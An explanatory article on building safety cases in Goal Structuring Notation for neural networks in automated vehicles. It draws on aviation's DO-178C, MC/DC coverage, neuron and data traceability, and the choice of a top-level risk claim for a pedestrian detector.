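# Safety Cases in Goal Structuring Notation for Neural Networks in Automated Driving

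## Neural networks in driving, safety cases and the notation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write one to convince people who did not build the system, usually a regulator or an independent assessor. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) shows this argument as a diagram of claims, supporting evidence and the reasoning that connects them. Nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft have had safety cases for decades. The argument is harder to make for automated vehicles because they rely on neural networks to perceive the road, predict what other road users will do and often choose a path, and nobody specified in advance how those networks should behave in each situation.

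### What the networks do in the vehicle

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the usual reference for how much of the driving a vehicle does. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Features at Levels 1 and 2 support a human driver, while an automated driving system, at Levels 3 to 5, performs the complete driving task.

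Engineers have traditionally split the driving task into a pipeline. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu et al., 2026) lists four stages: perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception finds the pedestrians, cars and lane markings in the camera, radar and laser data. Prediction estimates where the moving objects will go next, planning picks a manoeuvre and a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. A neural network can do the work of any one stage, or nearly all of the work in an end-to-end model, which *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines as a single network that maps sensor observations to actions or planned trajectories.

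Companies disagree about how far to go in that direction. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks, whereas Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, holds that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet its safety bar. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, and its own design is closer to an end-to-end system than the disagreement suggests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model, trained end to end, that still outputs recognisable objects and road features, plus a separate onboard layer that checks each trajectory the model proposes. These intermediate outputs are important for a safety case because they give engineers more to make claims about than a steering angle alone. If a network outputs "pedestrian, twelve metres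 ahead", for example, an engineer can make a claim about how often such outputs are right, and test it.

A neural network gets its behaviour from data, wherever it is used in the vehicle. It is in effect a very large formula with millions or more adjustable numbers. Developers give it recorded examples, such as images in which people have marked the pedestrians, or the steering of human drivers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs are close to the recorded answers. No line of the resulting program contains a rule about what a pedestrian looks like. Tesla used to write much of its driving behaviour as explicit code but replaced it with an end-to-end network. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes the company's explanation that "codifying human values was really difficult".

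One consequence is a kind of failure that was not central to traditional safety engineering. The computer can work perfectly and the program can run exactly as built, but the vehicle can still do something dangerous because the situation was rare or missing in the training data. Guan and colleagues describe a well-known form of this failure in networks that learn by copying human drivers. Good drivers seldom stray from their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back into it. After a small steering error, the network's view of the road is unlike most of its training data, so it steers a little worse, which makes the next view even less familiar. These errors can build up until the vehicle leaves its route or crashes. The developers of one such network, ChauffeurNet, had no faulty line of code to correct, so they added artificial disturbances to the training drives and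 changed what the training procedure penalised.

### Where safety cases came from

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) explains why the definition at the start of this section needs the words "acceptably" and "given". Absolute safety is unobtainable, so the case can only argue that the system is safe enough by some stated standard of tolerable risk. Almost anything is dangerous if misused (Kelly's example is a house-brick), so the case must also specify the setting in which it holds. "Assurance case" is the general term for an argument of this kind about any property, such as security.

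Safety cases developed in industries that had to convince a regulator that large and unusual plants were safe. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces them to the British nuclear industry, which used them for its designs after the Windscale accident of 1957 and was legally required to do so from 1965. Other industries still normally followed lists of prescribed precautions. In 1972 a British government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the means open. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. In Kelly's reading of Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail disaster, safety standards existed in both cases, but the operators had failed to demonstrate that they had thought about safety systematically.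 The Piper Alpha inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry, and within a decade the industry's reportable accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75 percent. This comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes after the disaster.

DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, specifies what developers must show without stating the argument behind those requirements. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, by contrast, requires a safety case.

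Early safety cases were written in prose, often badly. Tim Kelly, who reviewed a number of them, found hundreds of pages of analysis with little explanation of how it related to the safety objectives. Stephen Wilson, Kelly and John McDermid of the University of York reported in 1995, in a passage that Rushby quotes, that they had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases before they could find the argument in them. York developed GSN to address this problem. The university's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)* describes how a research project called ASAM first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of the parts of everyday arguments to industrial cases. Engineers needed to show their reasoning at several levels of detail, which Toulmin's scheme did not let them do. So in the early 1990s the group combined it with a software engineering technique that breaks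 a system's goals into smaller ones. Kelly's doctoral work, published in 1998, gave the notation clear meanings and a step-by-step method. By 2013 Adelard, which sells software for drawing GSN diagrams, was reporting that 75 percent of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

Users from industry and universities agreed on a common standard for the notation in November 2011 and revised it in 2018 and May 2021. Version 3 is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), based in England.

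### The elements and the two links

A GSN diagram has six basic elements. Almost any diagram of realistic size uses two more symbols, one for unfinished parts and one for parts kept elsewhere.

| Element | Shape | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, worded as a sentence that is either true or false |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that connects a goal to the smaller goals below it |
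| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence, such as a test report |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a goal or strategy |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The author's reason for a goal or for a choice of strategy |
| Undeveloped element | Hollow diamond under a goal or strategy | A sign that the author has not argued this part |
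| Module | Rectangle with a small tab | A pointer to an argument in a separate diagram |

Two kinds of arrow join the elements. A "supported by" arrow, with a solid head, runs from a goal to the strategy, smaller goals or solution that support it, or from a strategy to the goals beneath it. An "in context of" arrow, with a hollow head, runs from a goal or strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. Arrows therefore point away from the main claim, towards its support, and they must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

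A context or an assumption applies to everything below the element it is attached to, so an assumption near the top of a diagram applies to the whole argument even though it appears only once. A justification applies only to its own element. A solution makes no claim, so "Brake test report" can be a solution, but "the brakes work" is a goal and needs its own solution.

### A small example

An example about an electric kettle is enough to show how the notation works. It is written in words, which some readers prefer to diagrams. Holloway, of NASA's Langley Research Center, has proposed five text-based notations for people who find diagrams difficult.

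- **Goal G1:** The kettle is acceptably safe for boiling water in a home kitchen.
- **Context C1**, attached to G1: Product specification (adult users, indoor mains supply).
- **Strategy S1**, supporting G1: Argument over each hazard on the hazard list.
- **Justification J1**, attached to S1: Each hazard on the list has its own safeguard.
- **Assumption A1**, attached to S1: The hazard list is complete.
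- **Goal G2**, under S1: A kettle switched on without water turns itself off before it can start a fire.
- **Solution Sn1**, supporting G2: Report of dry-boil tests on thirty new kettles.
- **Goal G3**, under S1, undeveloped: No user can touch a live conductor.

Read from the top, the argument is that the kettle is safe because it has two hazards, fire and electric shock, and the design deals with both. The diamond under G3 means that the electric shock part has no evidence yet.

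Even if the manufacturer fills that gap with a good insulation test, a critical reader can still attack the argument in many places. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, is a useful guide to finding them. It treats each link in a GSN diagram as one of three kinds of assertion by the diagram's author: that the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one, that the context is the right one, or that the evidence is enough for the claim it supports.

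In the kettle example, the step to challenge is the one from G2 and G3 to G1. Pouring from a kettle with a loose lid can scald someone, and scalding is not on the list. A1 is therefore false, and G1 does not follow, even though G2 and G3 may both be true. The reason a set of smaller claims is enough to establish a larger one is called its warrant, and here the warrant was that nothing else about a kettle can seriously hurt anyone. The manufacturer now has to add a goal about the lid, with evidence, and should consider what else the list lacks.

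A subtler weakness in the evidence for G2 is that the laboratory tested new kettles, while G2 covers kettles in general, including one with five years of limescale on its cut-out switch. The test report itself may be sound, but its link to the claim is weak. SCSC warns reviewers not to challenge sound evidence when they should challenge how the author uses it.

### What a diagram cannot do, and the confidence argument

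A diagram can have any of these faults and still be drawn correctly. The kettle diagram followed every rule of the notation, but its main claim lacked support. SCSC states explicitly that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument. The notation lets the author set out the grounds for a claim, and the reader has to judge them. Kelly goes further, observing that a company can have a document called "the safety case" and still have no safety case, if the document contains no compelling argument.

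Judging the grounds is difficult because the arguments are seldom deductive proofs, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion. Most steps in a safety case are inductive, so true premises only make the conclusion likely. For example, thirty successful dry-boil tests are a reason to expect the next one to succeed, but they do not guarantee it. Rushby points out that there is no generally accepted method for measuring the strength of an inductive argument, so much depends on the reviewers' judgement.

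Engineers tend to put reassurances about their evidence into the diagram, such as that the laboratory was accredited, the testers followed the procedure and the software tool was reliable. Hawkins and colleagues found that safety cases built this way become large and rambling, which makes weak points hard to see. They proposed splitting the material into two arguments. The main one, called the safety argument, covers only the system, its hazards and what controls them. A separate confidence argument covers how far anyone can trust the evidence and reasoning in the safety argument. A small black square on a link in the main diagram, called an "assurance claim point", marks where a piece of the confidence argument belongs.

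Each such piece has to persuade a sceptic that there are good grounds for the assertion at that link, that the author has looked for the remaining gaps in knowledge, or "assurance deficits", and that these gaps are too small to worry about. For the kettle's dry-boil report, the grounds would include calibrated thermometers and a check that the kettles on the bench matched the model on sale. Limescale would be an assurance deficit that the manufacturer could not easily dismiss.

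SCSC's standard has a more elaborate example, an insulin pump whose safety case relies on a design document. One deficit is that the word processor might have corrupted the document. The confidence argument includes two responses: nobody has reported such defects in the word processor, and tests on the finished pump would expose an error in the document anyway. The second is much stronger because the tests give information about the pump that does not depend on the document, while a lack of reports may only mean that nobody was looking.

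Hawkins and colleagues allow a claim into the main argument only if it is about the system or its parts. Test reports and other products of development may appear there as solutions or context, but claims about their quality go into the confidence argument. For a network that detects pedestrians, the main argument would include the claim "the network detects pedestrians at night in time for the vehicle to stop". The claim "the people who labelled the night-time test images marked every pedestrian" would go into the confidence argument, at the link between the first claim and the test results that support it.

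## What aircraft software assurance requires and how much of it fits a neural network

Passengers' lives have depended on software in civil aviation for decades, so researchers who wanted to put neural networks into cars looked there for methods. In *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, Holloway wrote in 2012 that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. Most of the software on those aircraft had been assessed under earlier versions of the DO-178C standard. RTCA, an American standards body, published the current version in December 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same content as ED-12C.

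DO-178C is one acceptable way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the airworthiness regulations, according to *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. A developer who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. The standard lists objectives, suggests activities for meeting them and describes the evidence a developer should produce. A developer must meet the objectives but may replace the suggested activities with others if the regulator agrees.

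### From the safety assessment to the code

Before DO-178C is applied, a separate safety assessment of the whole aircraft system identifies the worst thing that could happen if the software malfunctioned, and this sets the software's design assurance level. The level determines how many objectives apply and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. The counts below are from Rapita Systems, a vendor of software verification tools.

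| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Decision coverage |
| C | Major | 62 | Statement coverage |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

The largest increase in objectives is from level D to level C. The level D objectives treat the program almost as a black box. The requirements must be right, and the finished program must meet them. Level C adds objectives for the program's internals, such as the design and the source code. Levels B and A add few new objectives, but many more of the existing ones require independence, meaning that someone other than the author must do the checking. Level A requires independence for 33 objectives, and level C for 8.

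Suppose an aircraft needs a warning for pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. The system requirement for this warning becomes a high-level software requirement to warn the crew when the aircraft is low and the landing gear is up. Developers refine it into low-level requirements, which must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. One of these might give the exact height and name the sensor signal. The developers also design an architecture that divides the program into components. A programmer then writes the source code, and a compiler turns it into the executable code that runs on the aircraft.

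Traceability links these layers together. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) explain in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* that a link from code to requirement can be as simple as a comment above a function that gives the requirement's number. Somebody has probably forgotten to implement a requirement that has no linked code, while code with no linked requirement may be unnecessary or do something nobody wanted. Aravantinos and Diehl see traceability as a practical substitute for a proper argument, because writing the link makes an engineer at least think about why the code is there, although the link does not record the reason.

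Testers derive their tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. Code that no test reached is a sign of a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function. Holloway insists that structural coverage is a way of judging whether the requirements-based tests were thorough, not a form of testing, although people in the industry talk loosely about "MC/DC testing".

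The wheels-up warning shows how the three grades of coverage differ. Its code could be a single line that sets the warning to "low **and** gear up". Each condition is either true or false, so there are four possible tests.

| Test | Aircraft low | Gear up | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True |
| 2 | True | False | False |
| 3 | False | True | False |
| 4 | False | False | False |

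Statement coverage only requires every statement to run once, so any one of these tests is enough. Decision coverage requires the warning to come out both true and false, which tests 1 and 4 achieve, but code with "or" typed instead of "and" would also pass both. MC/DC also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 differ only in height and give different results, and tests 1 and 2 do the same for the gear, so test 4 can be left out. The mistaken "or" would fail test 2, because the warning would sound for a low aircraft with its wheels down.

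Hayhurst and Veerhusen show in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that MC/DC needs n + 1 tests for n conditions joined by "and", whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024. The committee behind the standard chose MC/DC as a compromise because it wanted the logic of level A software fully explored but knew that exhaustive testing was impractical. In a 1999 industry survey that Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite, 74 percent of respondents still called the cost of MC/DC substantial or nearly prohibitive. They also cite a case study by Dupuy and Leveson in which the extra tests found important errors and reaching MC/DC cost little more than reaching a lower grade of coverage.

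### The argument that the standard leaves out

Although DO-178C is strict, it does not require a safety case. A developer submits plans, test results and other records, but never has to explain why they show that the software is acceptably safe. The standard also gives few reasons for its own objectives. According to Holloway, it has an implicit argument that experience suggests is adequate, but it is hard to analyse why.

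In September 2012 NASA and the FAA began a project called Explicate '78 to make that argument explicit. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, its final report, drew the argument for every level in a form of GSN that departs from the standard notation only in details, such as the shape of the assumption symbol. They kept to the wording of DO-178C wherever they could and refused to guess at reasons that the text does not give. The top of the level D argument is short:

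- **Goal:** Level D software does what it is meant to do and is acceptably safe in doing it.
- **Strategy:** Argument by correctness.
- **Assumption**, attached to the strategy: An effective safety assessment, outside DO-178C, stands behind the requirements given to the software.
- **Goal**, under the strategy: The high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements allocated to the software.
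- **Goal**, under the strategy: The executable code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements.

Both lower goals are necessary, because a program can satisfy the high-level requirements and still do the wrong thing if those requirements misstate what the aircraft needs. A confidence argument attached to the strategy covers the development process, including planning, version control and quality assurance.

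Low-level requirements enter at level C. After consulting DO-178C experts, Holloway and Graydon put them in the confidence argument, along with structural coverage. They found that everything separating level A from level B also concerns confidence. On this reading, low-level traceability and MC/DC are reasons to trust that the program meets its high-level requirements, rather than additional claims about what it does.

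The first of Holloway and Graydon's six observations about the finished argument is that its top-level strategy supports a claim about safety with evidence only about correctness. In general this is a bad inference, because correct software can be dangerous. It works in civil aviation only because a separate safety process is supposed to have put everything necessary for safety into the requirements. That process also chooses the assurance level. If it assigns level D to software that could bring down an aircraft, critical errors are more likely to go undetected, however carefully the developer follows the standard.

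Assurance under DO-178C depends on the system requirements. If these overlook a hazardous state, or even command the aircraft to enter one, software developed under DO-178C may well implement the mistake correctly. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 are the best-known example. Investigators found the main software-related faults in Boeing's specification of a flight-control function and in its risk assessment, rather than in the coding. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would be a poor fit for an industry whose software developers normally write their own requirements.

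The most awkward observation for neural networks is that the warrants are hard to find. For example, the level D argument concludes that the high-level requirements are satisfactory because they comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and are traceable. Neither DO-178C nor its supporting documents explain why those properties are enough, so Holloway and Graydon could only write a strategy stating that they are. Level C adds that the requirements must be verifiable and follow a written standard, again without explaining why this matters at level C and not at level D. Many other steps have the same gap. The committee that updated the standard had tried to write down a full rationale. Its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less about why, and less still about which objectives belonged to which level.

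The remaining observations are less surprising. Every branch of the argument ends in records such as test results, and DO-178C assumes these are complete but doesn't always require anyone to show it. Nobody can judge whether the lower-level arguments are adequate without the records of a particular project. Finally, an alternative route to approval based on explicit arguments looked feasible, and the FAA was already exploring one called Overarching Properties.

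Holloway and Graydon do not present their reconstruction as the only possible one, but nobody at the two conferences where they showed it expressed strong doubts about its fidelity. The missing warrants matter to anyone who wants to replace an objective. For example, a developer who proposes a substitute for MC/DC has to show that it contributes at least as much confidence, which is difficult without agreement on what MC/DC contributes.

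### Prescribed objectives or an explicit argument

Standards that tell developers in detail what to do are usually called prescriptive, although DO-178C leaves more freedom than the label suggests. In *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (2013), Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli, Tim Kelly and John McDermid at York compared how a prescriptive standard and an explicit safety argument would each give assurance in the software of an aircraft's wheel-braking system. They concluded that the two approaches complement each other. Even a developer who follows a prescriptive standard benefits from an argument, because the argument explains how the evidence supports the claim that the software is safe.

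A prescriptive standard collects precautions that experience has shown to be necessary, so developers don't have to rediscover them. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, give the example of version control, without which the program tested may not be the version in the aircraft. A standard may also teach good practice, keep incompetent firms out of the market and give assessors leverage to demand a better design. A free-form argument depends much more on the skill of its writer and reviewer. Some critics therefore want safety cases to prescribe specific analyses, as other branches of engineering do.

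Critics of prescriptive standards say that they are expensive, focus on process instead of what the software does, and have little direct evidence behind them. Aviation's safety record does not prove that the standards work because, as Graydon and Holloway note, careful developers might be the cause of both the conformance and the safety. Several participants in a workshop they organised in 2014 thought that the best teams would continue to build safe systems without the standards. The fall in offshore accidents after Piper Alpha has the same weakness as evidence for safety cases.

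Prescriptive standards work least well for new technology. Graydon and Holloway mention an old kind of rule against most backward jumps in a program, which may have prevented errors in assembly language but makes no sense in most modern programming languages. A neural network is a much larger change than a new programming language, so a developer cannot assume that an objective written for hand-coded software still serves its purpose, and someone has to make that argument for each objective.

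### The 2017 proposal from fortiss

In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) at fortiss, a research institute in Bavaria, identified three intentions behind existing certification practice: people should be able to understand the implementation, the implementation should be correct, and the specification should be valid. They proposed a change to serve each intention when the software is a neural network.

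| Intention | Existing practice | Change for a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable implementation | Trace the specification to the code in detail | Trace individual neurons to features |
| Correct implementation | Test, and measure coverage with criteria such as MC/DC | Drop MC/DC and add formal analysis against safety properties |
| Valid specification | Prototypes, design-time analysis and acceptance tests | Also validate the data, as a new type of specification |

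The table is a sensible reading of what the old practices were for, but its three replacements differ in how well they serve those purposes.

### Why MC/DC fails, and what formal analysis replaces

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed "activation function". In some networks this function is a smooth curve, such as the arctangent. The code then contains only arithmetic and no if-then branches, so the same instructions run for every input. A single test with any image therefore runs the whole program and satisfies MC/DC.

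Many other networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so every neuron contains a branch. A network with n of these neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Cheng and colleagues conclude from this exponential growth that MC/DC is intractable.

MC/DC does not require a test for every combination of ReLU outcomes, although the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. By the definitions that Hayhurst and Veerhusen quote, the choice inside a ReLU is a decision with only one condition, so the tester only has to observe both of its outcomes. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations but only 600 outcomes to observe, and any one photograph produces 300 of them. Some outcomes may be hard or impossible to trigger, but their number grows only in proportion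 to the number of neurons. The task is easier still if the programmer has written the ReLU once and applies the same line to every neuron, as is common. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) reports that a single randomly chosen input can easily reach 100 percent ordinary code coverage.

Cheng and colleagues are therefore right to drop MC/DC, though the better reason is that passing it shows little about how a network behaves. MC/DC checks the "and" that determines the behaviour of the wheels-up warning, but a network's behaviour depends on its weights. A network that recognises pedestrians and one that ignores them can run the same code, and the same photographs would give both full coverage of it. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) redefines MC/DC for neurons in adjacent layers, but this is a new criterion that needs its own warrant.

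The proposed replacement is formal analysis, a mathematical proof that the network's output satisfies a stated rule for every input in a defined range. For that rule, a proof is much stronger than any number of tests. Cheng and colleagues tried this on networks that suggest how a car should move on a motorway, based on 84 numbers describing the car's speed, the nearest vehicles and the road. The rule was that a network must never suggest a fast move to the left when a vehicle is on the left. Some of the networks they trained satisfied the rule, but others trained on the same data did not.

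They could state this rule in precise terms because the neighbouring vehicle's position was among the inputs. A network that works on camera images receives only the brightness and colour of each pixel, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) distinguishes robustness to small changes in the input, which has a natural mathematical form, from the requirement to detect everything that matters for the driving decision, which does not.

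Formal analysis also doesn't fully replace MC/DC. Structural coverage is meant to expose unintended functions, but a proof that the network never steers into a vehicle on the left doesn't show what else the network has learned to do.

### Does a neuron have a stable meaning?

Tracing neurons to features would mean recording what makes each neuron in the network active, such as wheels or vertical edges. Cheng and colleagues admitted that the techniques they had in 2017 could only partly achieve this. Later research suggests that better techniques will not be enough, because many neurons have no single meaning.

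*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how networks work internally, reports that researchers have repeatedly found neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. One explanation is that a network often has to represent more features than it has neurons, so it stores each feature as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Using a bigger network would not necessarily prevent this, because such neurons also occur in networks with spare capacity, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

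Some neurons have one clear meaning, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they can sit in the same layer as neurons with many meanings. A developer could label the neurons that have only one. But traceability is useful mainly when it is complete, because an assessor wants to know about any code that is left unexplained. If a network had a thousand unexplained neurons, trace links for the others would not help much.

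Even a clear label for a neuron may depend on how the engineers chose it. They usually show the network a set of images and look for the concept that best matches the neuron's activity. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat two questions as open problems: whether that concept faithfully represents what the neuron does, and whether a different set of images would lead to the same concept. They derive mathematical guarantees for both, but the guarantees apply to one trained network, and retraining from a different random start can give the neurons different roles.

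Patterns across neurons are a more promising unit than single neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that many of the patterns researchers extract have a much clearer meaning than single neurons, and that some have been shown to influence what the network does. Using patterns instead of neurons would improve the proposal from fortiss, but it still wouldn't provide the justification that aviation requires. In aviation, engineers link code to a requirement that justifies it. Linking a neuron or a pattern to "wheels" doesn't justify it, because there was no requirement for a wheel detector. The link tells the engineer something about how the network works, but not whether it should work that way.

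### Tracing the ingredients instead

A year later, Aravantinos and Diehl, also at fortiss, gave up on tracing the inside of the network. They argue that low-level requirements generally cannot exist for a function that needs a neural network. If engineers could break "recognise a pedestrian" down into steps precise enough to program, they would not need a network. They use one because decades of such attempts in computer vision did worse.

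Low-level requirements and architecture are, by definition, all the information a programmer needs to write the code. Training software produces a neural network, so Aravantinos and Diehl replace the low-level requirements with the information that this software needs: the training data, the layout of the network and the "learning configuration", which includes the measure of error used in training, the random starting values and the versions of the software and hardware. The trained weights become part of the product, alongside the hand-written code. They drop tests against low-level requirements and replace the high-level tests with a test data set, on which nobody can expect a 100 percent pass rate.

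Some of the resulting links are easy to make and useful, such as a record of which data version produced which weights. Linking requirements to data is harder. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in urban surroundings, every image in the data set is urban and gets the same link, so the link does not justify including any particular image. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore propose an intermediate document, a "domain coverage model", which splits "urban" into components such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image links to a component and each component to the requirement, so a missing kind of street shows up as a component without images.

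This is the most workable replacement for traceability in the literature discussed here. It can show why an image is in the training set, but not what the network learned from it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a joint report by the European aviation regulator EASA and the company Daedalean, which describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". The statistical part is the step from the data to the behaviour on new inputs. The paper also claims that a network does not give the same output for the same input, which is usually wrong once training is over and the weights are fixed. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still calls traceability from the operational domain to the network a key remaining challenge.

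### Can data serve as a requirement?

The third change in the 2017 table treats data as part of the specification. This makes some sense, since a mistake in the training examples is likely to become a mistake in the network's behaviour. For instance, Cheng and colleagues want developers to check that the data for training a driving manoeuvre contain no risky driving.

A requirement has to apply to situations that nobody has recorded. Two networks can give the same output for every training image and different outputs for a new one, and the training images do not determine which output is right. In a small example of this, Cheng and colleagues trained motorway networks on the same data, and some kept to the rule about vehicles on the left while others broke it. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) states that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification.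 The network may learn accidental details of the examples, and even a representative data set may contain few dangerous situations, because these are rare on the road. The road also changes after the recordings end.

Cleaning the data can also remove useful examples. Deleting every recording in which a driver strays towards the edge of the lane also deletes the recordings of drivers steering back. ChauffeurNet's developers had to make up for a shortage of such recoveries. It is reasonable to exclude risky driving from the manoeuvres a network copies, but the network should still see risky situations.

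A better approach is to write requirements for the data. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests that developers specify in detail what the training and test sets must contain, then verify the sets against that specification. Because the specification is written in words, a reviewer can dispute it. This is still difficult in practice. Practitioners interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reported trouble specifying data and annotations, maintaining traceability and breaking down requirements. The labels need a specification too. If nobody has decided whether a person on a scooter counts as a pedestrian, two annotators may label the same image differently, and a test against those labels has no clear meaning.

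None of this restores the strategy at the top of the DO-178C argument. Showing that software meets its requirements shows that it is safe only if those requirements cover everything safety depends on. An aircraft's safety assessors can plausibly write such requirements for a landing-gear warning, but nobody can write them for a network that has to recognise whatever may appear on a street. A developer could show that the network meets every written requirement without showing that it is safe. Its safety case therefore has to address safety directly, starting with how often and in what way the network may be wrong before the vehicle becomes dangerous.

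## Deciding what the safety case must claim

The top claim of a safety case determines what evidence can support it. A test report may be enough for the claim that a network meets its requirements, but a claim about harm to people also needs evidence about the rest of the vehicle and the traffic around it. Engineers should therefore decide on the claim before they collect the evidence. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2026) describes a widespread habit in the car industry of treating the safety case as a task to finish shortly before release. Engineers who work in that order tend to build the argument around the evidence they already have. The paper links this bias to severe incidents in aviation and elsewhere.

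### Three claims about the same network

The developers of a network that detects pedestrians in a driverless car's camera images could claim that the network functions correctly, that it meets its safety requirements, or that it adds only an acceptable amount of risk.

The most natural claim, "the network functions correctly", cannot be proved and is a poor guide to safety. To prove it, developers would need both a definition of the right output for every possible image, which nobody can write, and evidence that the network always produces that output. The claim is false if the network misses a pedestrian in one image, even if it detects the same person a tenth of a second later and the car stops comfortably. Conversely, a network could mark every pedestrian correctly but take two seconds over each image, and the car would hit people.

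Developers can test the claim "The network meets its allocated safety requirements in the stated domain." The allocated requirements are the network's share of the vehicle's safety requirements, which the vehicle's engineers divide among its parts. Developers support the claim with test results or mathematical proofs for each requirement, plus evidence that the tests represent the conditions in which the car will drive. A supplier who sells the network to several carmakers can make this claim without knowing much about their cars. Its weakness, as with DO-178C, is that the requirements may be incomplete or wrong.

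The claim "The network's contribution to the vehicle's remaining risk is acceptable" is directly about safety. To prove it, the developers need to know how often the network fails to report a pedestrian in time, how often the other sensors fail to make up for this, and how badly people would be hurt. They also need a threshold for acceptable risk. Much of this information is about the vehicle and the streets it drives on, so tests of the network alone cannot provide it.

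The best choice is to claim acceptable risk at the top and to use the claim about requirements as support. In GSN, the top of the argument about the pedestrian detector could look like this:

- **Goal G1:** The pedestrian detector's contribution to the vehicle's remaining risk is acceptable.
- **Context C1**, attached to G1: Definition of the operational design domain.
- **Context C2**, attached to G1: Criteria for acceptable risk.
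- **Context C3**, attached to G1: Version numbers of the network, the cameras and the software around them.
- **Goal G2**, under G1: The network meets its allocated safety requirements in the operational design domain.
- **Goal G3**, under G1: A network that meets these requirements adds no more risk than the criteria allow.

G3 is easy to leave out because testing the network produces no evidence for it. It justifies the step from G2 to G1, and is written as a claim so that somebody has to argue for it. In aviation, the separate safety assessment of the aircraft provides this justification.

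The operational design domain in C1 is the set of conditions in which the developers designed the system to work, such as road types, weather, light, speed and traffic. A narrow domain makes G1 easier to prove. If the domain excludes snow, the developers don't have to show that the network can detect pedestrians in snow, but the car has to detect when it starts to snow.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver-assistance feature that steers while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Its domain might be divided highways with clear lane markings. If the perception software wrongly classifies a road as meeting these conditions, the feature switches on and the driver lets go of the wheel on a road where the driver still needs to steer. A claim limited to a domain therefore needs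 a supporting claim that the vehicle recognises the limits of that domain.

### How much remaining risk is acceptable

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) recommends "absence of unreasonable risk" as the top claim for the vehicle as a whole. Engineers in automated driving largely agree on this definition of safety. The public may hear "safe" as a promise that nothing will go wrong, so Loba and colleagues want the case to state openly that some risk remains. The claim does not specify how much risk may remain. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk by what society finds unacceptable in a given context, which an engineer cannot measure with a test.

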